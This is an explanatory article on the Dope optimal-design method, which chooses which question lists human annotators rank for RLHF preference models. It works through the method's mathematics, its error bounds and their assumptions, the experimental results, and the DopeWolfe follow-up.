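# "Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation" by Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors

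## The problem: which questions to pay annotators to answer

Developers of language models pay people, known as annotators, to judge answers. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), a machine-learning paper by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, proposes an algorithm for choosing which questions annotators should see when the budget is limited. The algorithm, called Dope (short for D-optimal preference elicitation), is based on optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative measurements before an experiment. The authors prove that Dope's errors shrink as annotators answer more questions. In simulations on two public data sets, it matched the best result of the closest rival methods with less than a third of the questions.

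The seven authors did the work at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business. The first author is Subhojyoti Mukherjee of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and the last is Branislav Kveton. The team posted a first version in April 2024 as *Optimal Design for Human Feedback* and presented it that July at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They published the final version under its present title at NeurIPS 2024, another large machine-learning conference.

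### Preference models and what they cost

A language model first learns to continue text plausibly, which is different from answering a question the way a reader would like. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers collect preferences because nobody can write down what readers would like as a formula to optimise. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so developers ask them to judge answers.

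Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on such judgements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts. First, annotators compare candidate answers to the same question. Developers then fit a preference model (usually called a reward model in RLHF), which scores answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Christiano and colleagues had already used this approach in 2017 to learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots.

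In the last stage, the language model produces answers that no annotator has judged, and the preference model has to score them. A useful preference model therefore has to rank answers accurately far beyond the questions that annotators were paid to answer.

Estimates of what each question costs vary. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put a human preference label at about 1.30 dollars. They divided a crowdworker bill of at least 60,000 dollars from an earlier project by the number of samples, so the figure covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, estimates 10 to 70 cents per pair of answers, with each pair taking an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on that project, and they labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, labelling a data set the size of Anthropic's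 2022 release, which has 161,000 questions, would take more than a year.

Labour is also only part of the cost. Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars with a data vendor as small. It runs for around six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a good share of the early batches while the two sides agree on what the instructions mean.

Many teams now avoid the expense by having another language model do the judging. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at one to two cents per sample, including generating the conversation. They found that at equal budgets of up to 1,000 dollars, models trained on synthetic labels were at least as helpful as models trained on human labels. Human labels did better only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three base models. In summarisation, human labels never caught up. This somewhat narrows the audience for a method like Dope. A badly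 chosen question matters little when a label costs a cent, so choosing carefully is mainly useful to developers who have decided that they need human judgement and can't buy much of it.

For Mukherjee, Kveton and their co-authors, the choice of question matters because some answers reveal much more than others. Suppose annotators have already judged several hundred pairs in which a long answer competes with a short one. Another such pair will add little, but the first pair that compares a cautious answer with a blunt one may add a great deal. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which treats optimal design as its central tool for this problem, says that choosing questions well could cut annotation costs by 80%. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces this aim to the original form of RLHF, in which developers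 trained several reward models side by side and asked people about the comparisons on which the models' predictions differed most.

### Lists, features and a budget

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem to *L* questions with *K* candidate answers each. A question together with its answers is a *list*, which is what an annotator sees. Their conference poster gives the example of a question about what a firewall mainly does in a computer network. The four answers are that it encrypts data, speeds up connections, protects against unauthorised access, or stores and retrieves data. The annotator ranks all four, including the three wrong ones, putting protection first, then storage, encryption and speed.

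Each answer enters the mathematics as a *feature vector*, *d* numbers that represent the question and the answer together. The authors assume that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = x · θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d

Here x is the feature vector and θ holds the *d* weights, which are unknown and the same for every question. If *d* = 2 and θ = (0.5, −0.5), an answer A with features (0.8, 0.2) has a true score of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. An answer B with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 0, and an answer C with features (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.3, so the correct order is A, B, C.

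The developer has a budget of *n* queries, each of which sends one list to an annotator. The same list can be sent more than once, which helps average out the independent noise in each judgement. After the last query, the algorithm estimates θ from the replies, computes a score for every answer, and sorts the answers within each of the *L* lists, including lists that no annotator saw.

The shared weights make this last step possible. One of the paper's experiments has 2,000 questions with five answers each, so there are 10,000 unknown scores, but all of them follow from 100 weights. A few hundred well-chosen rankings can narrow down those weights considerably, which they could hardly do for 10,000 unrelated scores.

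This is also the most idealised part of the set-up. In practice, a reward model is usually a neural network whose internal features change as it trains, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues fix the features beforehand and learn only the weights.

The paper also simplifies the budget by counting every query as one unit, whatever the list contains. Annotators in the Skywork project took anywhere from ten seconds to five minutes over a pair, so two plans with the same *n* could differ a good deal in price. The price could also depend on the length of the lists, since ordering five answers is more work than choosing between two.

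### Scores or rankings

Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors consider two kinds of feedback that an annotator might give on a list of answers. With *absolute feedback*, the annotator scores each answer separately. Each score is the answer's true score plus random noise. The noise is independent across answers, averages to zero, and produces large errors no more often than a bell curve with a standard deviation of one would. Search companies collect roughly this kind of data when they pay people to grade how relevant a page is to a query.

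With *ranking feedback*, the annotator puts all *K* answers in order and gives no scores. This is much closer to RLHF practice. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings, if they collect them, as extra information. One reason, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that people often find comparing easier than scoring on an absolute scale, and do it more reliably. Most projects show two answers at a time, but annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked between four and nine per question, according to the lecture notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). Longer lists are attractive because a ranking of nine answers gives the order of 36 pairs at once.

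To learn from rankings, the algorithm needs an assumption about how they arise from the true scores. The authors adopt the *Plackett-Luce model*, which builds a ranking from the top down. The annotator picks the first answer at random from the whole list, with better answers more likely to win, then picks the second from those that remain, and so on to the end. Write s₁ for the true score of the answer that the annotator placed first, s₂ for the second, and so on down to s_K. The probability of the whole ranking is then

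exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)] × … × exp(s_K) / exp(s_K)

The last factor is always 1, since only one answer is left to pick. With two answers the formula shrinks to the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

In the example above, answers A and C have scores of 0.3 and −0.3. Since exp(0.3) is about 1.35 and exp(−0.3) about 0.74, the annotator prefers A with probability 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.74), or roughly 65%, and picks the worse answer about one time in three. With B added to the list, the annotator returns the correct order A, B, C with probability 1.35/3.09 × 1/1.74, or about 25%, compared with 17% for a random order. A single ranking is therefore weak evidence when the scores are close, which is why the budget matters so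 much.

Both formulas depend only on the differences between scores. If every score in a list rose by ten, all the probabilities would stay the same. Rankings can therefore show that A beats C and by how much, but not whether both answers are good or both are poor.

The most doubtful assumption is probably the single θ, which implies that all annotators share one set of tastes and that their disagreements are noise. The team first presented the work at a workshop on assumptions like this one. In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the workshop's organisers, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues, called the usual assumptions "highly questionable" and listed the homogeneity of the population among them. *Lecture 8* adds that an annotator's culture and even the on-screen interface affect the single number that a reward model produces. Dope inherits this problem from the preference models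 it serves. Choosing better questions makes the estimate of the shared weights more precise, but it won't help if annotators have no weights in common.

### Counting the mistakes

Mukherjee and colleagues judge the final orderings by their *ranking loss*, the number of answer pairs that the algorithm puts in the wrong order. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C. If the algorithm returns B, A, C, only the pair A and B is wrong, so the loss is 1. If it returns C, A, B, the loss is 2, because C is ranked above both A and B. The reversal C, B, A gets all three pairs wrong, so its loss is 3. Statisticians call this count the Kendall tau distance.

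The total loss is the sum of the losses on all *L* lists, so a question whose answers can't be ranked reliably adds errors only from its own pairs of answers.

The ranking loss counts each misordered pair as one mistake, whether the two true scores are nearly equal or far apart, though misordering a pair with very different scores is surely worse for training a language model. The loss also gives the top of a list no more weight than the bottom. Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors mention measures from search research that could replace it, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain, which rewards getting the top places right, but leave them for later work.

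### Two problems that look similar

This task resembles *best-arm identification* with a fixed budget, a problem from the literature on bandits, the standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error, but its goal is broader. In best-arm identification, a researcher has a limited number of trials to find the best of several options. For the firewall question, that would mean finding only the top answer, the one about unauthorised access. Mukherjee and colleagues want to rank all four answers correctly, and to do so for every question. RLHF gives some reason to care about the lower ranks. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, so a preference model must often separate flawed answers from worse ones.

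The other related problem is learning while serving users, as a search engine does when it tries out different orderings of its results. Researchers study this as *online learning to rank* and, where the feedback consists of comparisons, as *dueling bandits*. The system must respond to whatever question a user brings and can't choose the next one. Each experiment affects a real user, so researchers typically score such a system by its regret, the total shortfall of its responses during learning compared with the best ones it could have given. With annotators, the developer chooses the questions and pays people to look at bad answers, so showing a poor answer does no harm. Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors therefore left online ranking algorithms out of their experiments, because those algorithms wait for the environment to supply the question and don't address how to choose one.

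The closest earlier work, by Mehta and colleagues and by Das and colleagues, lets the learner choose what to ask about, but only among pairs of answers. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the choice to lists of any length. They also plan all the questions before collecting any replies, whereas most bandit algorithms revise their plan after every round. A fixed plan cannot adapt to the replies, but a developer can give it to a data vendor all at once, and many annotators can work through it at the same time.

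## How the method chooses the questions

Dope allocates its query budget using a *design*, which gives each of the *L* lists a probability π(i). If the budget is 500 queries, annotators will see a list with probability 0.02 about ten times, and they will never see a list with probability zero.

The developer knows every answer's features before collecting any labels, and these features are enough to calculate how precisely a given design would estimate the weights θ.

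### The design matrix

Mukherjee and colleagues represent list *i* by a matrix A_i with *d* rows. Under absolute feedback, its columns are the feature vectors of the *K* answers. Under ranking feedback, each column is the difference between two answers' feature vectors, with one column for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because rankings depend only on differences between scores. The *design matrix* is the weighted sum

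V = π(1) A₁A₁ᵀ + π(2) A₂A₂ᵀ + … + π(L) A_L A_Lᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. V has *d* rows and *d* columns, and it sums up how much an average query reveals about each direction in feature space.

The three answers in the earlier list have features (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). If annotators score the answers, the list contributes a matrix with 0.93 on the diagonal and 0.57 off it, which carries some information about both weights. If they rank the answers, the entries are 0.54 on the diagonal and −0.54 off it, and the matrix carries information about the difference between the two weights but not their sum. This is because each answer's features add up to one, so raising both weights by the same amount raises all three scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

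The inverse of V measures the uncertainty in the estimated scores. Under absolute feedback, if *n* queries follow the design exactly and the noise has variance one, the estimated score of an answer with features x has variance xᵀV⁻¹x / n. These variances sum to tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i) / n over a list's answers, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

A *G-optimal* design makes the worst of these list totals as small as possible. In symbols, it minimises

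g(π) = the largest value of tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i) over all lists i

Keeping the worst case small is close to what the developer wants, because then no list has badly estimated scores. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of V instead. After *n* queries, the plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant means a smaller volume. The determinant is easier to work with because its logarithm is a smooth, concave function of the probabilities, so a computer can find the maximum without getting stuck on a lower peak.

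### One odd question in a hundred

Mukherjee and colleagues give a small example with three features. Suppose there are 100 questions with two answers each, and annotators give scores. For 99 of the questions, the answers have features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the last question, they have features (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so only this question gives information about the second weight.

An ordinary list contributes a matrix with 1, 0, 1 on the diagonal, and the odd list one with 0, 1, 1. If the odd list has probability *p*, the design matrix is

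V = diag(1 − p, p, 1)

however the remaining probability is split among the other 99. Inverting V gives a total of 1/(1 − p) + 1 for an ordinary list and 1/p + 1 for the odd one. The determinant is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Both totals are then 3, and any other *p* would push one of them higher, so the same design is also G-optimal.

Uniform sampling sets p = 1/100, which gives the odd list a total of 101. Since uncertainty is inversely proportional to the number of queries, uniform sampling needs about 34 times as many queries (101/3) to reach the same worst case. With 100 queries, there is a 37% chance that it never selects the odd list, and then the answers give no information about the second weight.

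| Probability of the odd list | Total for an ordinary list | Total for the odd list | Average over all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (uniform) | 2.01 | 101 | 3.00 |
| 0.09 (best average) | 2.10 | 11.95 | 2.20 |
| 0.50 (D- and G-optimal) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The table also shows that the optimal design spends half the budget on the one odd list, so the other 99 end up with less precise scores than under uniform sampling. Averaged over all the lists, the two designs are equally good. A developer who cares about the average would do best to give the odd list about 9% of the queries. Mukherjee and colleagues mention the average as a possible objective but leave it for later work.

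The factor of 34 comes from an extreme case in which 99 lists are copies of one another. Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors describe uniform sampling as competitive on real problems, where the features may already cover the space fairly evenly.

### Why maximising the determinant works

It is no accident that both criteria pick p = 1/2. The paper's central mathematical result, which the authors call the matrix Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, applies whenever the columns of all the list matrices together span the *d*-dimensional feature space. Under that condition, the following three statements are equivalent:

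- π minimises the worst-case total g(π).
- π maximises log det V.
- g(π) = d.

The theorem also guarantees an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists, however many lists there are.

The proof starts from the gradient. If the probability of list *i* rises slightly, log det V rises at the rate tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i), which is exactly the list's total uncertainty. The next step is to average these totals, weighting each list by its own probability:

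Σ π(i) tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i) = tr(V⁻¹ Σ π(i) A_iA_iᵀ) = tr(V⁻¹V) = d

The last equality holds because V⁻¹V is the identity matrix, which has *d* ones on its diagonal. In the example, uniform sampling gives an average of 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 2.01, which is 3, the value of *d*. A maximum can't be smaller than an average, so g(π) is at least *d* for every design.

Suppose that π maximises log det V. Moving a little probability from the whole design to list *i* changes log det V at the rate tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i) − *d*. If this rate were positive for any list, π would not be the maximum. So tr(A_iᵀV⁻¹A_i) is at most *d* for every list, and since g(π) can't be below *d*, it equals *d*. Conversely, if g(π) = *d*, no such move increases log det V, and because log det V is concave, π must maximise it.

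The limit on the number of lists is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a symmetric *d*-by-*d* matrix. When a design uses more lists than that, their matrices A_iA_iᵀ are linearly dependent, so one can shift probability among the lists without changing V. Continuing the shift until one probability reaches zero removes a list, and repeating this brings the number down to the limit.

In the example, the limit is six lists, but two are enough. For larger problems, the limit can be too high to be useful. In the paper's experiment with 2,000 questions and 100 weights, the limit is 5,050 lists, which is more than the number of questions.

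The same design is best under both criteria, but the criteria can rate other designs very differently. In the example, the optimal design needs about a third as many queries as uniform sampling when measured by the determinant, but only one thirty-fourth as many when measured by the worst case. A solver that stops early may therefore come close to the best determinant while a few lists still have large uncertainties. Computing g(π) provides a check, because it falls to *d* only at the optimum.

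### An older equivalent

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the original theorem in 1960 for measurements that each involve a single feature vector. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates it with the same three conditions, but with xᵀV⁻¹x in place of the trace. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the theorem geometrically, with the points where xᵀV⁻¹x ≤ d forming the smallest ellipsoid centred on the origin that contains all the feature vectors.

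Mukherjee and colleagues replace each vector with a matrix because an annotator who sees a list judges all its answers together. With two lists of two answers each, the original theorem would assign a probability to each of the four answers, while the matrix version assigns one to each list, so answers in the same list always have the same probability.

Statisticians had a result equivalent to this generalisation more than fifty years before Mukherjee and colleagues presented it as their main technical contribution. An experiment is *multiresponse* if each trial produces several measurements, such as the benefit and the side effects of a dose. Fedorov (1971), in *The design of experiments in multiresponse case*, proved that D-optimal and minimax designs coincide for these experiments. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Equivalence theorem of D-optimal equal allocation design for multiresponse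 mixture experiments*, restate Fedorov's theorem with a trace criterion whose optimal value is the number of parameters. If the measurement errors are independent and have variance one, the formulas in the 2021 paper become the same as those of Mukherjee and colleagues.

The limit on the number of lists also has a precedent. *ForLion* (2023), a paper on computing D-optimal designs, takes the same limit from a 2014 work by Fedorov and Leonov. Mukherjee, Kveton and their co-authors contribute by using this mathematics to choose lists for preference learning and by analyzing the resulting rankings.

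The literature on optimal design also provides algorithms for computing such designs. Liu, Yue and Lin (2013), in *Optimal design for prediction in multiresponse linear models*, credit one to Fedorov's 1972 book. Somogyi, Rosa and Harman (2024), in *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Optimal Design of Multi-Response Experiments*, offer a newer one that repeatedly trades probability between pairs of points and typically converges faster than the alternatives. They also show that when each trial yields *s* measurements, a design may need as few as *d*/*s* points, rounded up. For the three-feature example, that gives two points, which matches the number of lists found above.

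### The algorithm step by step

Dope takes the features of every answer and a budget of *n* queries, and proceeds as follows:

1. Build the matrix A_i for each list, from the answers' features under absolute feedback or from their differences under ranking feedback.
2. Find the probabilities that maximise log det V.
3. Draw a list at random according to these probabilities, send it to an annotator and record the reply. Repeat until the budget runs out.
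4. Estimate θ from all the replies. Absolute feedback calls for ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. For rankings, Dope picks the weights that make the observed rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model.
5. Score and sort the answers in every list, using the estimated θ.

Drawing lists at random in the third step avoids having to convert fractional allocations, such as 2.6 queries for a list, into whole numbers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes finding the best whole-number allocation as a challenging combinatorial problem. Rounding every allocation up is simple but can add as many as d(d + 1)/2 queries, which is 666 when *d* is 36. Random drawing keeps to the budget, but when the budget is small, the lists that annotators see may differ noticeably from the plan.

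The second step uses only features, so the whole design is ready before labelling begins, and the developer can read the selected questions first. This seems worth doing because D-optimality favours lists with unusual features. If the odd list in the example were odd because of a garbled answer, Dope would still allocate half the budget to it.

How much a fixed design loses depends on the type of feedback. With absolute feedback, the uncertainty about θ depends on which lists annotators saw and not on how they scored them, so using their replies to choose later lists wouldn't reduce it faster. It could still improve the sorting. Once early replies show that the answers in one list have very different scores, the remaining budget would be more useful on lists with close scores, but Dope can't reallocate it. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be optimal for ranking.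 With ranking feedback, the information in a reply also depends on the unknown θ, so adapting to replies could help reduce the uncertainty, but a variant that recomputed the design partway through showed no clear benefit in their test.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also from 2024, presents a similar method for pairs of answers. The method also selects all the comparisons in advance with an optimal design and fits the preference model once, after the labels come in.

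The computation takes little time compared with collecting the labels. Mukherjee and colleagues used CVXPY, a general-purpose Python package for convex optimisation, and needed 4.7 seconds for 100 lists, 21 seconds for 400 and 50 seconds for 800. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of lists, and if that continued, Anthropic's 161,000 questions would take a little under three hours.

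### Choosing which answers to show

Dope chooses which questions to ask, but it shows annotators every candidate answer to each one. This is impractical when a question has 100 answers, as in web search, because nobody can rank 100 items carefully. The developer then has to choose which *K* of the *N* answers to show. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, ICML 2025) addresses this problem with a successor to Dope called DopeWolfe. Kalantari and Kveton worked on both papers.

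In principle, Dope could treat each possible subset of answers as a separate list. With 100 answers, this is manageable for pairs (4,950) and triples (161,700). But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers, too many for a solver to store a probability for each.

DopeWolfe builds on the Frank-Wolfe method, which improves a design one list at a time. At each step, the method computes every list's total uncertainty, picks the list with the largest total, and moves some probability to it from all the others. It chooses the amount that raises log det V the most. In the three-feature example, the first step from uniform sampling moves 49.5% of the probability to the odd list and reaches the optimum.

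With trillions of subsets, even finding the one with the largest total is impractical. DopeWolfe therefore draws a new random sample at each step, of up to 100,000 subsets in the largest experiments, and picks the subset with the largest total in that sample. It computes the uncertainty of each pair of answers only once per step, so the total for a subset of ten answers is the sum of 45 stored numbers. Each step adds at most one subset to the design, so the program stores only the subsets with non-zero probability.

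Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the method still converges to the optimum, but their guarantee is weak for large problems. Its bound on the number of steps grows with the number of subsets divided by the sample size, a factor of about 170 million for ten answers out of 100. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best subset, which is surely too pessimistic, because a good subset also helps. No such slowdown appeared in practice, where DopeWolfe settled after 200 steps on one data set and 1,500 on another. But the researchers couldn't compute the exact optimum at this size, so it is unclear how close the final designs came to it.

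For triples out of 100 answers, 1,000 steps took 1,647 seconds, or about 27 minutes, on a server with 128 virtual processors. About 100 steps were typically enough for similar results, which cuts the time to 165 seconds.

The authors first tested DopeWolfe with simulated annotators on three data sets. BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL come from search research and have 100 candidate answers per question, while Nectar has seven chatbot answers per question. DopeWolfe produced better rankings than uniform sampling on all three. The authors report that it needed about a tenth as many queries on Nectar.

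They then used the relevance rankings that come with BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL instead of simulated replies. DopeWolfe had a lower ranking loss than uniform sampling on both data sets at every *K* they tried. It also had a higher normalised discounted cumulative gain for the top ten places. Both methods improved as annotators ranked more answers at a time.

These results are more realistic than simulations from a Plackett-Luce model, but the conditions were still favourable. The rankings were fixed and free of noise, so asking about the same subset twice would have returned the same reply. Mukherjee, Kveton and co-authors chose features rich enough to reproduce the true order, 98 for BEIR-COVID and 78 for TREC-DL. The model had almost as many weights as there were answers to rank, so it had little need to generalise to answers that annotators never saw, which a preference model in RLHF must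 do.

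## What is proved, and under which assumptions

Mukherjee and colleagues prove four upper bounds on Dope's mistakes after *n* queries, two for each type of feedback. Two of the four limit the *maximum prediction error*, which is the largest sum of squared errors for any list. These are errors in the list's estimated scores or, for rankings, in the estimated differences between scores. The other two limit the expected ranking loss, the number of misordered pairs over all lists.

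| Feedback | Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Maximum prediction error | O((d² + d log(1/δ)) / n) |
| Absolute | Expected ranking loss | Sum over all pairs of 2 exp(−Δ²n / 8d) |
| Ranking | Maximum prediction error | O(K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ)) / n) |
| Ranking | Expected ranking loss | Sum over all pairs of exp(−Δ²n / (CK⁴d) + d) |

As before, *d* is the number of features and *K* the number of answers in a list. δ is the risk of failure that the developer accepts, so with δ = 0.05 the bounds on prediction error hold with a probability of at least 95%. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, and C is another constant, whose value the authors don't give. Δ is the *gap* between the true scores of two answers to the same question, so it differs from pair to pair.

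Doubling the budget halves the bounds on prediction error. The terms in the bound on ranking loss shrink exponentially with the budget, but more slowly for pairs of items with similar mean rewards. If the gap between two items' mean rewards is half as large, the same guarantee requires four times as many queries.

### Design quality and estimation error

The proof for absolute feedback separates the choice of lists from the estimation of the weights. Write θ̂ for the estimated weights and M for *n* times the design matrix. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, then gives

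squared error on list i ≤ tr(A_iᵀM⁻¹A_i) × (θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)

The first factor measures the quality of the design. By the equivalence theorem, it is d/n for the worst list. The second measures how far the estimated weights are from the true ones, and with probability 1 − δ it is at most 16d + 8 log(1/δ). Multiplying the two gives

maximum prediction error ≤ (d/n) × (16d + 8 log(1/δ))

Only the first factor depends on which lists annotators see. The same proof therefore works for uniform sampling, with g(π)/n in place of d/n. In the three-feature example, g(π) is 101 for uniform sampling and 3 for the optimal design, so the bound for uniform sampling is about 34 times larger.

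With *d* = 36, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 216. The expected squared error on any single list is at most d/n, or 0.36. Much of the difference arises because the bound covers every possible list at once. A developer with 400 lists of four answers could instead get a bound of about 8 by applying another lemma from the paper to each of the 1,600 answers and adding up the failure probabilities.

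### The bounds at small budgets

The ranking-loss bound for absolute feedback is just as conservative. For a pair with a gap of 0.5, again with *d* = 36 and *n* = 100, it is 2 exp(−0.25 × 100 / 288), or about 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. With 500 queries, the budget of a test described below, the bound is still 1.3. It falls below 0.05 only near 4,250 queries.

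Dope probably does much better than this. With 100 queries, each score has a variance of 0.09 and Dope misorders the pair about 12% of the time, assuming that the noise is normal, that the four answers in a list share its uncertainty equally, and that the errors in their scores are uncorrelated.

The bound is loose partly because the proof treats the two scores separately. Misordering the pair requires an error of at least half the gap in at least one score, and the proof bounds each error using the uncertainty of the whole list. Applying the same lemma directly to the difference between the scores gives exp(−Δ²n / 4d), which reaches 0.05 at about 1,730 queries, still far more than 100. The theorem shows that the mistakes eventually disappear, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy, and the evidence for Dope at small budgets has to come from experiments.

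For rankings, the bound is weaker still because of the "+ d" in the exponent. A term drops below 1 only when *n* exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ², which is about 83,000 × C for pairs of answers with the same gap and number of features. C is probably large, since the last step of the proof absorbs a factor of 16e⁸ (about 48,000) into it. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the guarantee becomes informative only after billions of comparisons.

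The proof of this bound also appears to contain a slip. It omits a factor of K(K − 1)/2 that appears in the proof for prediction error. Restoring it would turn K⁴ into K⁶, which would weaken the guarantee for longer lists but not for pairs, where the factor is 1.

### Do longer lists make the problem harder?

Taken literally, the factor K⁶ means that a developer who moves from two answers per list to five needs 244 times as many queries for the same guarantee. This is odd, because a longer ranking contains more information. In the paper's simulations, the ranking loss on the largest set of lists fell from 0.57 with two answers to 0.45 with five, although both figures had wide uncertainty.

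A K² in the factor comes from the number of pairs in a list. The remaining K⁴ comes from a bound on the estimated weights in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), who write that their bound is "likely to be loose in terms of the dependence on K".

Zhu and colleagues also analyse the estimator used for InstructGPT, which splits each ranking into pairs and treats every pair as a separate comparison. Their bound for it contains no power of *K*. With that estimator in step four of Dope, the same argument would give *K*² instead of *K*⁶. But they also prove that the full Plackett-Luce estimator is more precise when there is plenty of data, so splitting isn't necessarily better in practice. The *K*⁶ therefore looks like a product of the analysis rather than a reason to prefer short lists.

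### Planning comparisons without knowing the weights

Rankings pose a difficulty that absolute scores don't, because the information in a comparison depends on θ, which the developer is trying to learn. If the better of two answers wins with probability *p*, which depends on θ, the information is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the answers are equally good and about 0.02 when one wins 98% of the time, since the annotator's choice is then almost certain.

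Mukherjee and colleagues replace this unknown quantity with a lower bound that holds for every θ they allow. The bound is the same for every list, so it doesn't affect which design is best, and Dope can ignore it. They call this a worst-case design.

The paper assumes that the feature vectors and θ have length at most one, so scores lie between −1 and 1. For pairs, the better answer then wins with a probability p of at most 0.88, and p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. The worst-case uncertainty is therefore at most about 2.4 times what the ideal design would achieve.

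The alternative is a *plug-in* design, which spends part of the budget on a first estimate of θ and plans the remaining queries as if that estimate were correct. "Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation" compares the two approaches on a synthetic problem with pairs of answers, 36 features and 500 queries, averaging over 100 runs. The plug-in versions use Dope's design for the first 100 to 400 queries. Another design uses the true θ, which a developer would not know.

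| Design | Maximum prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.79 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in after 400 queries | 19.75 | 0.104 |
| Plug-in after 300 queries | 30.52 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 200 queries | 65.75 | 0.114 |
| Plug-in after 100 queries | 100.39 | 0.142 |
| Optimal, using the true θ | 9.22 | 0.092 |

Dope had a lower prediction error than every plug-in design, especially those that switched early. The designs differed much less in ranking loss, which is what the developer ultimately cares about. Switching after 300 or 400 queries gave a slightly lower ranking loss than Dope, but the differences are small relative to the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. Knowing the true θ would have cut the ranking loss by 14%, so even a perfect plug-in had little to gain here.

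The authors see no strong reason to adopt plug-in designs, which are also harder to implement and analyse. They note that an earlier plug-in algorithm by Mason and colleagues needed at least 6,536 exploratory rounds for a problem with only three features. The authors' own test supports the simpler method, but it covers one synthetic problem and one basic plug-in scheme. A scheme that updated its estimate repeatedly, or accounted for error in it, might do better.

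### How realistic are the assumptions?

All four bounds require scores that are exactly linear in features fixed before labelling begins. Thekumparampil and colleagues keep this assumption in their follow-up and defend it on the grounds that such models have a long history in learning to rank. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a language model, the features are usually the output of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. They add that the InstructGPT team trained these features further while fitting the reward model, and that they hold them fixed only to simplify the theory. If the features change in training, Dope has optimised its design for a representation that the final model doesn't use. If the true scores aren't linear, extra queries won't remove the error, because the estimate converges to the linear model that best fits the lists in the design, and that model may fit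 other lists poorly.

The proofs, as well as the interpretation, depend on the assumption that all annotators share a single θ. Suppose instead that each annotator has personal weights that vary around a common average. Under absolute feedback, an annotator who likes long answers will score all the long answers in a list too high. If these differences are treated as noise, the errors within a list are related, while the theorem requires them to be independent. With rankings, two equally large groups with opposite tastes would produce an estimate near zero, however many labels the developer bought. The paper does not address this, and the limitations it lists in the conference's checklist are the non-adaptive design and the lack of lower bounds.

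"Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation" uses the Plackett-Luce model because it is standard, but the model has a known weakness with similar answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, so each comes first half the time, and the developer adds a near copy of one of them. The model predicts that the other will now come first only a third of the time, whereas a real annotator would probably still prefer it half the time and regard the two copies as tied. Candidate answers from the same language model are often near copies. The model also treats repeated queries on a list as independent, which is plausible if different annotators answer them but not if the same person sees the list twice. Long lists are also a problem because people can't keep many items in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

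The limit on vector lengths, which "Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation" describes as common in the literature on bandits, restricts how clear a preference can be. A developer can always shrink the features to a length of one, but the weights must then grow to produce the same scores. If annotators agree 99% of the time that a correct answer beats a nonsensical one, the gap between their scores is about 4.6, well above the permitted maximum of 2. Relaxing the limit also weakens the guarantee. The bound by Zhu and colleagues for full rankings contains a factor that grows about 3,000-fold when the largest permitted score doubles from one to two.

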